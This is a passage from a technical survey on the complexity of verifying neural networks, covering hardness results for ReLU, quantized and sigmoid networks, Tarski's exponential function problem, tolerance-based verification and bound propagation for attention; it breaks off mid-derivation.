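These constructions use the weights and biases −1, 0, ½ and 1, a combination that training is unlikely to produce. Sälzer and Lange show that, for any positive rational numbers c and d, reachability is still NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases are all −c, 0 or d, again with simple conditions.

The proof gives up 0 and 1 as truth values. It uses the gadget

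disc(x) = d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx)

which is zero only at x = 1/c and x = −d/c². These two numbers now stand for true and false. With c = d = 1, for instance, disc(x) is 1 − |x|, and the truth values are 1 and −1. Each variable also gets a second input for its negation, and an extra output forces the second input to be minus the first. Where a gadget needs some other constant, the network multiplies it up: sending d through two units with weight −c gives dc². The result has eight layers, whatever the formula.

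Even the zero weight is unnecessary if the other two values are −c and c and the conditions may relate several variables to each other. A zero weight means no connection, and Sälzer and Lange get the same effect by giving a unit a twin that computes the same value and weighting one by c and the other by −c, so that their contributions cancel. Reachability is therefore NP-hard even for networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer and every weight is 1 or −1.

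They also limit the number of connections. The or gadget adds three literals, but a chain of ReLUs can take them in stages:

or′(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) − x₃))

If all three inputs are 0, the innermost and middle ReLUs both return 1, and the result is 0. If any input is 1, the middle ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. Each unit in this gadget has at most two inputs, and the problem stays NP-hard for networks built entirely from ReLUs with at most two inputs each. With one input per unit and simple conditions, the network would consist of separate functions of one input, which are easy to check one by one.

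Verification remains NP-hard even if each ReLU has only one input, provided that other units may output plain weighted sums. In Sälzer and Lange's proof of this, the ReLUs occur only in the bool gadgets, and each clause becomes an output that must be at least 1. As written, the proof has a small gap, because it requires the bool results to sum to 0 but doesn't bound the inputs, so bool(½) = −½ and bool(1.5) = ½ can cancel. Restricting the inputs to [0, 1] closes the gap, since bool is never positive there and the sum is therefore 0 only if every term is 0.

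### Four units per layer

All these networks get wider as the formula grows. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm bound the width and let the depth grow instead. They prove that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four inputs, four outputs and at most four units in any hidden layer.

Four inputs can't give a thousand variables one number each, so a single number has to store a whole string of bits. The obvious choice is a binary fraction, but it fails for two reasons. The strings 0111… and 1000… both give ½. And a function that reads the first bit has to jump from 0 to 1 at ½, whereas the output of a ReLU network never jumps. The construction therefore writes the number in base 4, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The string 101 becomes

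3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375

Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The gap from ½ to ¾ leaves room for a continuous function to climb from 0 to 1, for example

b = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3)

For x = 0.859375 this gives 1.4375 − 0.4375 = 1, the correct first bit. The expression 4x − 1 − 2b then removes that bit and leaves 0.4375, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code for the remaining string 01. Reversing this operation adds a new bit to the front of the string.

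Reading, removing and adding bits is enough to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and rewriting one bit at a time. The first of the network's four coordinates stores the tape to the left of the head. The second stores the machine's current state and the rest of the tape, and the third is scratch space.

The fourth coordinate deals with inputs that aren't valid codes. An input condition made of linear inequalities admits a whole region of points, and almost all of them have a 0 or a 2 somewhere among their base-4 digits. The network can't repair these inputs first. Valid codes have gaps between them everywhere, so a continuous function that sends a whole connected region to valid codes has to send all of it to the same one. The network can detect bad digits, though. Before each step it computes

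err(z) = ReLU(3 − z − ReLU(5 − 2z − ReLU(2 − z + ReLU(1 − z))))

for z = 4x. The result is 0 if z lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, and positive elsewhere between 0 and 4. For x = 0.6, z is 2.4 and the error is 0.4. The fourth coordinate keeps the largest error so far, using the identity max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), so it can rise but never fall. The output condition requires it to be 0 at the end, which excludes every input that made the machine read an invalid digit. Digits that the machine never reads may be invalid, but they can't affect the outcome. (The number ½ passes, and rightly so: in base 4 it is 0.1333…, the code for 0111….)

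To get the NP-completeness result, one takes a machine that checks a proposed certificate and stacks one copy of the network for each step. But one can also keep a single copy and feed its output back in as the next input. The question is then whether some starting point in a given region reaches a target region within T rounds. Its complexity depends on how the question states T:

- if T is in unary, as a row of T strokes, the problem is NP-complete;
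- if T is in binary, it is NEXPTIME-complete;
- with no limit on the number of rounds, it is undecidable.

Writing a limit of one million rounds takes a million strokes in unary but only 20 digits in binary, so a short question in binary can ask about exponentially many rounds. In the undecidable case, the starting region can be a single known point. The only difficulty then is deciding whether the computation ever reaches the target, because there are no other inputs to search.

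Repeated blocks occur in practice when a network controls a machine and its decisions affect its next input. However, the upper two levels of the ladder depend on exact arithmetic. Each move along the tape multiplies a coordinate by 4, so an error of size e grows to about 4ᵏe after k moves, and a 32-bit fraction holds only 16 base-4 digits. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm believe that verification would be easier than those two levels if the blocks never stretched distances, but they leave the question open.

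*Iterated Narrow Networks* reports that networks with one unit per layer can be verified in polynomial time. It is not known whether the same is true for two units per layer. For three, companion work proves that verification is NP-complete, but only for inputs already in the base-4 code.

### A handful of inputs

When an algorithm lists the regions of a network, its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs d. For one hidden layer with n = 1,000 ReLUs and d = 10 inputs, it takes about nᵈ = 10³⁰ steps. An algorithm with running time 2ᵈ × n² would take only about a billion steps on the same network. Parameterized complexity studies this difference. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) × N^c, where f can be any function, N is the input length and c is a constant that doesn't depend on d.

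W[1] is a class of problems that apparently lack fixed-parameter algorithms. Its standard example is clique, the problem of finding k points in a graph of n points such that every two are joined by an edge. Trying all sets of k points takes about nᵏ steps, and nobody knows how to remove k from the exponent. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] reduces to it by a translation that keeps the parameter small. A fixed-parameter algorithm for one W[1]-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in W[1], which most theorists consider impossible.

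Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer gives a positive output for at least one input is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d. The reduction from 3SAT does not work here because the input dimension has to stay small. They start instead from a version of the clique problem in which each point has one of k colours and the clique must contain one point of each colour. Their network has only k input neurons, one for each colour, and the value of each neuron determines which point of that colour is selected.

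Suppose points A and B are red, C and D are blue, and the only edge runs from A to D. The points A, B, C and D are numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each pair of these numbers has a different sum, so the sum identifies the pair. The network adds up narrow spikes of height 1, each built from three ReLUs. The red input has spikes at 1 and 2, the blue input has spikes at 4 and 8, and the sum of the two inputs has a spike at 9, for the edge from A to D. Inputs 1 and 8 match three spikes, so the output is 3. Inputs 2 and 8 give only 2, because no edge has the sum 10.

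In general, the output can reach k + k(k − 1)/2, with 1 for each colour and 1 for each pair of colours, exactly when the graph has the required clique. Otherwise the maximum output is at least 1 lower. After subtracting a suitable constant, the output is positive for some input exactly when the clique exists. The problem gets harder with depth. With h hidden layers it is W[h]-hard, where W[2], W[3] and so on are larger classes above W[1].

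Unless W[1]-hard problems have fixed-parameter algorithms, no algorithm can run in a time like 2ᵈ × n², where the exponent of n doesn't depend on d. W[1]-hardness still allows a running time like n to the power √d. Froese and colleagues' lower bound excludes that under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithms.

If depth is unlimited, deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input, since the number of linear pieces can multiply from layer to layer. A related problem is deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output. This is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of input variables d, with an algorithm that runs in time (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial. Froese and colleagues show that this advantage also disappears with a second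 hidden layer.

### Estimates and counts

Approximating a network's robustness can also be hard. The true safe radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision, measured here by the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can always output a radius that is guaranteed to be safe and is within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) vanishes as n grows. For 1,000 neurons, ln n is about 6.9. If we take the asymptotic statement at face value, an efficient program can't guarantee to certify more than about a seventh of the true safe radius on every such network. This version of the theorem doesn't need the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It also doesn't rule out estimates that are off by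 a larger factor, such as n.

Some other quantities are NP-hard to approximate within any multiplicative factor. Froese and colleagues point out that this is true of a network's largest output over a region, because any such approximation reveals whether the maximum is above zero. They prove the same for the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it, in networks with two hidden layers. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that for networks of width 4 with outputs between 0 and 1, finding the worst output to within any fixed absolute error below ¼ is also NP-hard.

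We might also ask how many inputs are unsafe, which would tell us more than whether one exists. Counting them only makes sense if the number is finite, as when the inputs come from a grid. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that this counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting the certificates of an NP problem. The standard example is counting the satisfying assignments of a 3SAT formula.

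The proof follows the reduction by Katz and colleagues and relies on the fact that such a reduction can preserve the number of solutions. The example formula with four variables has ten satisfying assignments, and the network built from it with exact bool gadgets meets its output condition at exactly ten points among all real inputs. Counting solutions is at least as hard as reachability, because anyone who knows the count also knows whether it is above zero.

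Approximation does help here. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm that estimates the count with probabilistic bounds in a fraction of the time. Even with plain random sampling, if 3,000 inputs are all safe, then with 95% confidence fewer than about one input in a thousand is unsafe. But no such estimate can distinguish a count of zero from a very small one, as verification requires.

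### Low-bit arithmetic

The networks in all these theorems compute with exact numbers, but real networks round. Quantized networks round most coarsely, storing weights and intermediate values in a few bits, often eight, to save memory and time. Each unit computes its weighted sum, rounds it to the nearest permitted value, and clips it to a fixed range. Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic, so verifying the idealised network doesn't verify the quantized one.

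A quantized network has finitely many inputs, but 784 pixels with 256 levels each still allow 256⁷⁸⁴ images. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that reachability with linear conditions is still NP-complete for these networks. The gadgets for 3SAT need only constants such as 0, ½ and 1, which a few bits represent exactly, and their sums never exceed the number of clauses. Membership in NP is easier to show than for real numbers, because every input has a fixed number of bits and can itself be the certificate.

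An earlier theorem seems to contradict this. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most theorists expect it to be larger. Their result differs because their output conditions can apply logical operations to the individual bits of a number, and because the problem's input gives the number of bits in binary.

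The proof starts from formulas such as "for every a and every b there is a c such that …". The variables a and b have four combinations of values, which the network represents by constant bit strings, 0011 for a and 0101 for b. The input supplies a third string, with one value of c for each combination. The output condition evaluates the formula in all four positions at once and requires the result 1111. With 30 variables under "for every", each string has 2³⁰ bits, more than a billion, but writing that width takes only 31 binary digits.

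Henzinger and colleagues conclude that the extra hardness comes from the quantized network, since satisfying the bit-level conditions alone is only NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the conditions, because with linear conditions the problem stays in NP even if the bit width is given in binary (provided that rounding the network to that width takes polynomial time). Their other results suggest that neither explanation is complete. If the network's weights are already stored at the given width, the problem is NP-complete even with bit-level conditions, because a network with billion-bit weights takes more than a billion bits to write down. The jump to PSPACE needs both bit-level conditions and a short input that specifies an enormous width. With both, the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and between PSPACE and NEXPTIME for general floating-point numbers.

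Verifying an 8-bit network with ordinary robustness conditions is still no harder than NP, but it can be slow. Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit classifier of handwritten digits with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The better of two existing methods settled 92.9% of the images at the smallest perturbation radius but only 1% at a radius four times as large. Their own method settled 100% and 55.7% at those radii. Most of the improvement came from first computing a range for every unit and then removing the pieces of each activation function that the range rules out. Without that simplification, the number of images settled over all radii fell from 318 to 88.

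## What happens when the activation function is a curve, such as the sigmoid?

Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability is in NP for every piecewise linear activation function. Their proof needs the straight pieces, because a certificate that says which piece each unit uses leaves only a linear program to solve. Many networks use smooth curves instead. The best-known one is the sigmoid,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

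which climbs from 0 to 1 in the shape of a stretched S. The function tanh climbs from −1 to 1 and is the same curve at a different scale, since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. Neither contains a straight piece, so no certificate of this kind can make the constraints linear. Reachability may then be harder than anything in NP, and for the sigmoid no known algorithm is guaranteed to answer every question.

### A witness that is not a fraction

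The simplest curved activation function is squaring, f(z) = z². A network with one input and one squaring unit computes y = x². If we ask whether an input between 0 and 2 can produce the output 2, the answer is yes, but the only witness is √2, which is irrational. A ReLU network that has a witness also has a rational one, because its values are fixed by linear equations, whereas the equation here is quadratic. The activation pattern doesn't help either, because z² has only one piece, so the checker still has to solve the original quadratic equation.

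We could describe the witness as "the positive solution of x² = 2", which is short and exact. The difficulty is that checking facts about such descriptions can itself be hard. Suppose a network has n non-negative inputs and outputs their squares and their sum. The output condition requires the squares to equal given whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and the sum to be at least k. Only one input can qualify, so there is nothing to search for, and the whole question is whether

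√a₁ + … + √aₙ ≥ k

*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) lists this problem among those that nobody has placed in NP. Sums of square roots can be very close without being equal. For example, √10 + √11 is about 6.4789 and √5 + √18 is about 6.4787. The known bounds don't guarantee that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to tell whether such a sum reaches k.

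Not every quadratic condition causes this trouble. If we measure robustness with Euclidean distance, the ball around an example is round, and Wurm notes that the linear-programming certificate fails even for networks with piecewise linear activations. For a ReLU classifier, we can repair the certificate. Once it gives the activation pattern and the wrong class, we only need to find the point closest to the example in a region bounded by linear inequalities. This is a convex quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time, and its solution is rational. The equation x² = 2 is different because it is not convex. Both √2 and −√2 satisfy it, but the points between them don't.

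### From squares to products

Squaring units can also multiply, because

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

For 3 and 5 this gives (64 − 9 − 25)/2 = 15. Three squaring units and a weighted sum can therefore compute the product of any two values in the network. Other polynomials of degree two or higher also work. For f(z) = az² + bz + c, the combination f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) + f(0) equals 2axy. If the degree is higher than two, we first reduce it to two by subtracting shifted copies of the polynomial, as in (z + 1)³ − z³ = 3z² + 3z + 1.

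A network that can multiply can express systems of polynomial equations. Deciding whether such a system has a real solution is a special case of the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether some choice of real numbers makes a given formula true. The formula is built from variables, the constants 0 and 1, addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons such as < and =, and the words "and", "or" and "not". The class ∃ℝ (read "exists R") contains all the problems that reduce to this one in polynomial time, and "∃ℝ-complete" means for this class what "NP-complete" means for NP.

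The class ∃ℝ lies inside PSPACE. It contains all of NP, because a formula can restrict a variable to 0 or 1 and so use it as a truth value. Schaefer and colleagues write that NP and ∃ℝ could be equal, but that researchers usually consider this unlikely. One ∃ℝ-complete problem is to find the smallest number of guards who can together see every point of a polygonal art gallery. Achieving that number may require placing guards at points with irrational coordinates.

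Reachability for networks with squaring units is in ∃ℝ, since we can give every unit's value its own variable and write an equation such as h = s² for each unit. To prove hardness, we can start from a restricted problem that Abrahamsen, Adamaszek and Miltzow proved ∃ℝ-complete. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, uses a version of it as well. All its variables lie between ½ and 2, and every constraint has one of two forms:

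u + v = w or u · v = 1

For instance, the constraints b + b = a and a · b = 1 together give 2b² = 1, so a must be √2 and b must be 1/√2. It may seem surprising that products equal to 1 are enough to express all polynomial equations. But they give us reciprocals, and reciprocals give us squares. The difference 1/x − 1/(x + 1) equals 1/(x² + x), and taking the reciprocal again and subtracting x leaves x². (The full proof also has to scale the values so that they stay between ½ and 2.)

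To translate the constraints into a network, each variable becomes an input between ½ and 2. The sums go into the input condition, which allows any linear equations. For each product constraint, three squaring units compute u · v, and the output condition requires the result to be 1. Some input meets both conditions exactly when the constraints have a solution. Reachability is therefore ∃ℝ-complete for networks with a single hidden layer of squaring units, and the same argument works for any other fixed non-linear polynomial with rational coefficients.

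### Uncertain weights

Products also appear when every unit only computes a weighted sum, if the weights are unknown. Multiplying an incoming signal by a fixed weight gives a result that is linear in the signal, but if the weight can vary too, the result is a product of two unknowns.

Weights can vary in practice because radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in the memory that stores them, and analogue chips represent each weight only approximately. We might therefore ask whether any weights within given tolerances, combined with some allowed input, produce a forbidden output. For a network with no activation function, linear programming solves this problem in polynomial time if the weights are fixed, but Wurm proves that it is ∃ℝ-complete if they are uncertain.

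The proof uses a network with one input, which is fixed at 1. A variable v of the restricted problem becomes a weight, and a unit that multiplies the input by this weight has the value v. For a constraint u · v = 1, the network has a further weight q, which it uses in two places:

m = q · u and o = q · 1

The output condition requires o = v and m = 1. The first equation makes q equal to v, so the second means u · v = 1. Sums go directly into the output condition. For the constraints b + b = a and a · b = 1, the network reaches its target only if one weight is exactly √2, even though it contains no curve or kink.

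The restricted problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even when the tolerances are small and each variable has its own very short interval. Wurm can make every tolerance smaller than any chosen fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. Some complete verifiers encode each ReLU with a binary switch variable, and this encoding is linear only because the weights are constants. If the weights were variables too, it would be non-linear, and no other polynomial-size linear encoding with binary variables could replace it unless NP = ∃ℝ.

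The theorem depends on using the same weight in two places. Convolutional layers do this by applying the same small set of weights across a whole image, so a fault in one stored weight affects many connections. The complexity is open for networks in which every connection has its own weight and its own tolerance, and for networks in which only one weight is uncertain.

Training raises the same issue because it searches for weights that produce given outputs, and Wurm notes that training ReLU networks is also ∃ℝ-complete. The new theorem shows that multiplying an unknown weight by a signal is enough for this kind of hardness, even without ReLUs or a search for the best weights.

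### Sigmoids and Tarski's question

We can describe √2 as a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, but the sigmoid can produce transcendental numbers, which solve no such equation (apart from 0 = 0). For the input 1, it gives the transcendental number e/(1 + e), about 0.731.

Wurm points out that it might then be impossible to tell which of a network's outputs is largest, even for a single known input. If two outputs differ, we will eventually find the difference by computing more digits of each. But if they are equal, the digits will keep matching, and we will never know whether the next one will differ. An algorithm therefore needs some other way to recognise exact equality.

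Logicians faced this problem long before there were neural networks to verify. As *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) recounts, Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical words and the phrases "for every" and "there is". In the same 1951 work, he asked whether this remains true if the statements may also contain the exponential function, a question known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

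Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that an algorithm for Tarski's problem exists exactly when there is one that verifies all networks built from four activation functions. These are ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and a less common function called NLReLU:

NLReLU(z) = ln(1 + ReLU(z))

One direction is easy. Suppose we have an algorithm for Tarski's problem and want to verify a network. For a sigmoid unit with sum s and output h, we write

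(exp(s) + 1) · h = exp(s)

Similar equations describe the other units, and the input and output conditions are already inequalities between real numbers. The reachability question therefore becomes a statement of the kind Tarski asked about, which the algorithm decides.

For the other direction, suppose we have a complete verifier and want to decide statements that contain multiplication and exponentials. The network's weights are fixed, so it can't multiply two unknowns directly. Isac and colleagues first construct the logarithm. For x ≥ 1 this takes one unit, since NLReLU(x − 1) = ln x. For x between 0 and 1, they use the inverses of the sigmoid and tanh:

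σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x)

2 · tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves ln x − ln(1 + x), and adding NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x) gives ln x. For x = ½, the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931, or ln ½.

A network can't run a sigmoid backwards, but the reachability question can. We add an input a and require σ(a) = x in the output condition. The only value of a that meets the condition is σ⁻¹(x). Exchanging the roles of x and y in "y = ln x" gives the exponential function in the same way. Multiplication follows from

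ln(uv) = ln u + ln v

for positive numbers, with separate cases for zero and negative ones.

This still covers only statements that begin with "there is", because a reachability problem is to decide whether a suitable input exists. Tarski's problem also includes statements that mix "there is" with "for every". Isac and colleagues handle these mixed statements using a theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie about the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). An algorithm can rewrite any statement about this function so that it contains only "there is", and a decision procedure for the rewritten statements would also yield one for the full exponential function.

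The second half of the proof needs NLReLU, so the equivalence is not yet known for networks with only sigmoids, or with only sigmoids and ReLUs. If an algorithm for Tarski's problem exists, it can be used to verify sigmoid networks. If none exists, no algorithm can verify every network that mixes the four functions, but there might still be one for ordinary sigmoid networks.

Training doesn't need the unusual function, because the weights are unknown and so products of unknowns already appear. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) shows that training networks with sigmoid units is equivalent to deciding "there is" statements with exponentials. The paper also shows that training is undecidable for networks with sine units. Because the sine function oscillates forever, we can use it to force an unknown n to be a whole number. We can define π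 as the only zero of the sine between 3 and 4, and sin(πn) = 0 exactly when n is whole. No algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. The exponential function only rises, so this argument for undecidability doesn't apply to it.

### Schanuel's conjecture

Most of the hope for a positive answer to Tarski's question rests on a conjecture about numbers. Take m numbers c₁, …, cₘ that are independent over the fractions, meaning that no weighted sum of them with rational weights is zero unless all the weights are zero. Schanuel's conjecture says that among the 2m numbers

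c₁, …, cₘ, exp(c₁), …, exp(cₘ)

at least m are algebraically independent, which means that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them (again apart from 0 = 0).

*Joint distribution of leftmost digits in positional notation and Schanuels's conjecture* (2026) gives a simple consequence of Schanuel's conjecture. Let c₁ = ln 2 and c₂ = ln 3. They are linearly independent over the rational numbers, because no power of 2 equals a power of 3 except 1. The conjecture then implies that at least two of the numbers ln 2, ln 3, 2 and 3 are algebraically independent. Neither of those two can be 2 or 3, since every rational number is a root of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients, so they must be ln 2 and ln 3. The same argument works for the logarithms of any set of different primes.

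Roughly speaking, if the conjecture is true, two expressions with exponentials are exactly equal only when the equality follows from rules like exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b). An algorithm could then test whether two expressions are equal by running two searches side by side, one that computes digits until it finds a difference and one that looks for an algebraic proof of equality. One of the searches would always succeed.

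Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the real version of Schanuel's conjecture implies a positive answer to Tarski's question. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* proves the related result that, under this conjecture, a natural list of axioms for the exponential function is enough to prove or disprove every statement about it. In principle, a computer could go through all possible proofs from such a list until it proved or disproved a given statement. The conjecture is needed to guarantee that this search ends, but not to trust the answer, because anything that follows from true axioms is true.

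Neither question has been settled. In April 2026, Bollig wrote that the status of Tarski's problem was unknown. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026), an October paper on graph neural networks, still assumes Schanuel's conjecture in its proofs. In November, *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) called the conjecture "widely open".

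We don't need the conjecture if the network has only one hidden layer. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), a paper on verifying systems controlled by neural networks, replaces each input x with a new unknown t = exp(x/D), where D is a common denominator of the weights. An exponential such as exp(3x/D) is then t³, so the sigmoids become fractions of polynomials, and Tarski's algorithm for polynomials can decide the question.

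Ivanov and colleagues assume that certain constants are rational, including exp(b) for every bias b in the hidden layer. But exp(b) is irrational for every nonzero rational b, so networks with ordinary decimal biases don't satisfy these assumptions, which the paper calls mild. The proof also works without them if the biases and input bounds are rational, because all the new constants are then powers of a single number, exp(1/M), for some whole number M. This number is transcendental, so a polynomial with rational coefficients is never zero there unless it is zero everywhere. We can therefore always find the sign of such a polynomial at exp(1/M) by computing enough digits, and Tarski's algorithm requires no other information about the constant.

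The method no longer works with a second hidden layer. The first layer's outputs are ratios of polynomials in t, and the second layer puts them inside another exponential. No substitution of this kind removes both levels of exponentials at once.

### Allowing a small error

All these difficulties come from questions about exact equality. If we accept a small error δ, they disappear, and the problem returns to NP.

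For x² = 2, if the output only has to be within 0.01 of 2, then 1.414 is a valid witness, because 1.414² = 1.999396. In general, though, we can't just enlarge the target region slightly and ask an exact question about the new one, because the largest output might lie exactly on the new border, and deciding whether it does would be as hard as before. So we need a range in which either answer is acceptable.

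*Iterated Narrow Networks* states the problem in this form. The input consists of a network whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1 in every coordinate, an input region and a target region that linear inequalities describe, and a positive rational number δ. The correct answer is

- "yes" if some allowed input gives an output at distance at most δ from the target region;
- "no" if every allowed input gives an output at distance more than 2δ from the target region.

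Distance here is Euclidean. The definition also assumes that one of the two cases holds, which makes this a promise problem. An algorithm must answer correctly when that assumption is true and may give either answer when it isn't.

Suppose a network has one output, outputs of 0.8 or more are forbidden, and δ is 0.01. The algorithm has to answer "yes" if the largest possible output is at least 0.79 and "no" if it is below 0.78. If it is 0.785, either answer is acceptable.

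A "no" proves that the network is safe, because the algorithm must answer "yes" if any output comes within δ of the forbidden region. A "yes" means only that some output comes within 2δ of the region, so it may be a false alarm. The algorithm is therefore sound, and it is incomplete only for networks whose safety margin is at most 2δ.

The gap between δ and 2δ also explains why the problem is in NP. The certificate is an input with rounded coordinates. Rounding changes the output a little, and the checker adds more error because it can only approximate the sigmoids. If the total error is at most δ/2, the checker can accept whenever the computed output is within 1.5δ of the target. It will then accept a suitable certificate in every "yes" case and reject every certificate in a "no" case.

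The certificate must also be short, and its length depends on how much the network can magnify a difference between two inputs. If each of ten layers stretches distances by a factor of at most 100, the whole network stretches them by at most 10²⁰, so about 23 decimal places per coordinate are enough for δ = 0.01. In general, the number of digits grows with the logarithm of the stretching factor, and for a sigmoid network this logarithm is polynomial in the length of the question. The same reasoning applies to uncertain weights if the certificate also contains a rounded value for each weight. Deep networks of squaring units are an exception, because repeated squaring can stretch distances too much for the certificate to stay short.

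The problem is still NP-hard, because the answer to a 3SAT question can have a large effect on a network's output. In Wurm's clause-counting network, an unsatisfiable formula keeps the output at least 1 below the target. This gap is wide enough to allow a tolerance and to replace each ReLU with a smooth function such as ln(1 + exp(1000z))/1000, which never differs from ReLU(z) by more than 0.0007.

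*Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that the problem with tolerance is NP-complete even if no layer has more than six units, two more than the hardness proof for exact ReLU networks needs. The theorem covers the sigmoid, tanh and nearly all other activation functions in common use, and it makes three demands on the function:

- It must be continuous and not a polynomial.
- At some point it must have a non-zero slope, with the slope varying continuously nearby. Around such a point the curve looks almost straight, so a unit can pass on a value nearly unchanged.
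- A polynomial-time algorithm must be able to compute its values and a bound on how steep it gets in any bounded interval.

Isac and colleagues report a similar NP-completeness result from earlier work, for reachability with an error tolerance and activation functions of limited steepness. They also show how to reduce output conditions with "and", "or" and "not" to the question of whether a single output can be at least 0. This helps tools that support only one kind of question, but the reduction may change what the tolerance means. The conditions y ≥ 0 and y/1000 ≥ 0 are equivalent when they have to hold exactly. With a tolerance of 0.01, the first allows y to go down to −0.01 and the second to −10. A user therefore has to consider the scale of the outputs when choosing δ.

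A method with tolerance also cannot prove some properties exactly. For example, it cannot prove that two networks compute the same function. It can at best prove that their outputs never differ by more than some small amount. This matters less for safety conditions, since rounding can invalidate even an exact proof about the ideal network. A "no" with tolerance δ carries over to the program that runs the network, as long as the program's rounding errors change the output by less than δ.

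## Why are scalar products and links between positions hard to bound?

A sound but incomplete verifier can replace every kink or curve in a network with straight lines above and below it and compute with those lines, which gives a somewhat pessimistic answer. In a feed-forward network, all the error in this method comes from the activation functions. Self-attention adds another source of error because it multiplies unknown numbers together. It also lets a change in one word affect every position, so the bounds take more computation.

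### Bounding a feed-forward network

Suppose the three-ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers receives x₁ between 2 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 3. Since x₂ is positive, the output is y = h₁ + h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = x₂. The first ReLU's input, s = x₁ − x₂, can range from −1 to 3, so that ReLU may be on or off.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives every unit an interval and adds the intervals up. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 1 and 3, so the method puts y between 1 and 6. The true range is 2 to 4. The computed interval is too wide because the method doesn't account for both units depending on x₂. They can't both be 3, since h₁ is 3 only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ is 3 only when x₂ is 3.

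Linear bound propagation keeps track of this dependence. For s between −1 and 3,

s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ ¾(s + 1)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. Substituting both lines into y = h₁ + x₂ gives

y ≤ ¾(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + x₂ = ¾x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¾ ≤ 4.5

y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁ ≥ 2

Most of x₂ cancels in the upper bound and all of it in the lower one, so the result is 2 to 4.5, much closer to the truth.

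In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. For an upper bound on the output, it replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with the unit's upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear expression in the previous layer's units, and the verifier repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. If every input coordinate can move by up to ε, the largest value of the final expression is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For a Euclidean ball of radius ε, the length of the coefficient vector replaces that sum. The verifier needs the range of each unit's sum before it can draw the lines, so it goes through the layers from first to last and does a separate backward substitution for each.

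*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, a version of this method that also handles sigmoids and other curves, bounding them with tangents and lines between two points on the curve. An earlier method for ReLU networks required the upper and lower lines to be parallel. CROWN can choose their slopes separately for each unit, which increased the certified radius by up to 26%. It certified a radius for a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

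Between the activation functions, the network only multiplies unknown values by fixed weights and adds the results. A linear expression stays linear under these operations, so the verifier can propagate it through them without error.

### Two unknowns in one product

An attention score is a scalar product qᵢ · kⱼ. If the vectors at positions i and j can both change, every term in it is a product of two unknowns. The head later multiplies the attention weights by the values, and both of these can change too. (Softmax, which comes in between, needs bounds of its own.)

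To continue with linear expressions, the verifier needs a plane below the surface z = xy and a plane above it. Let x lie between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying out (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives the lower plane

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

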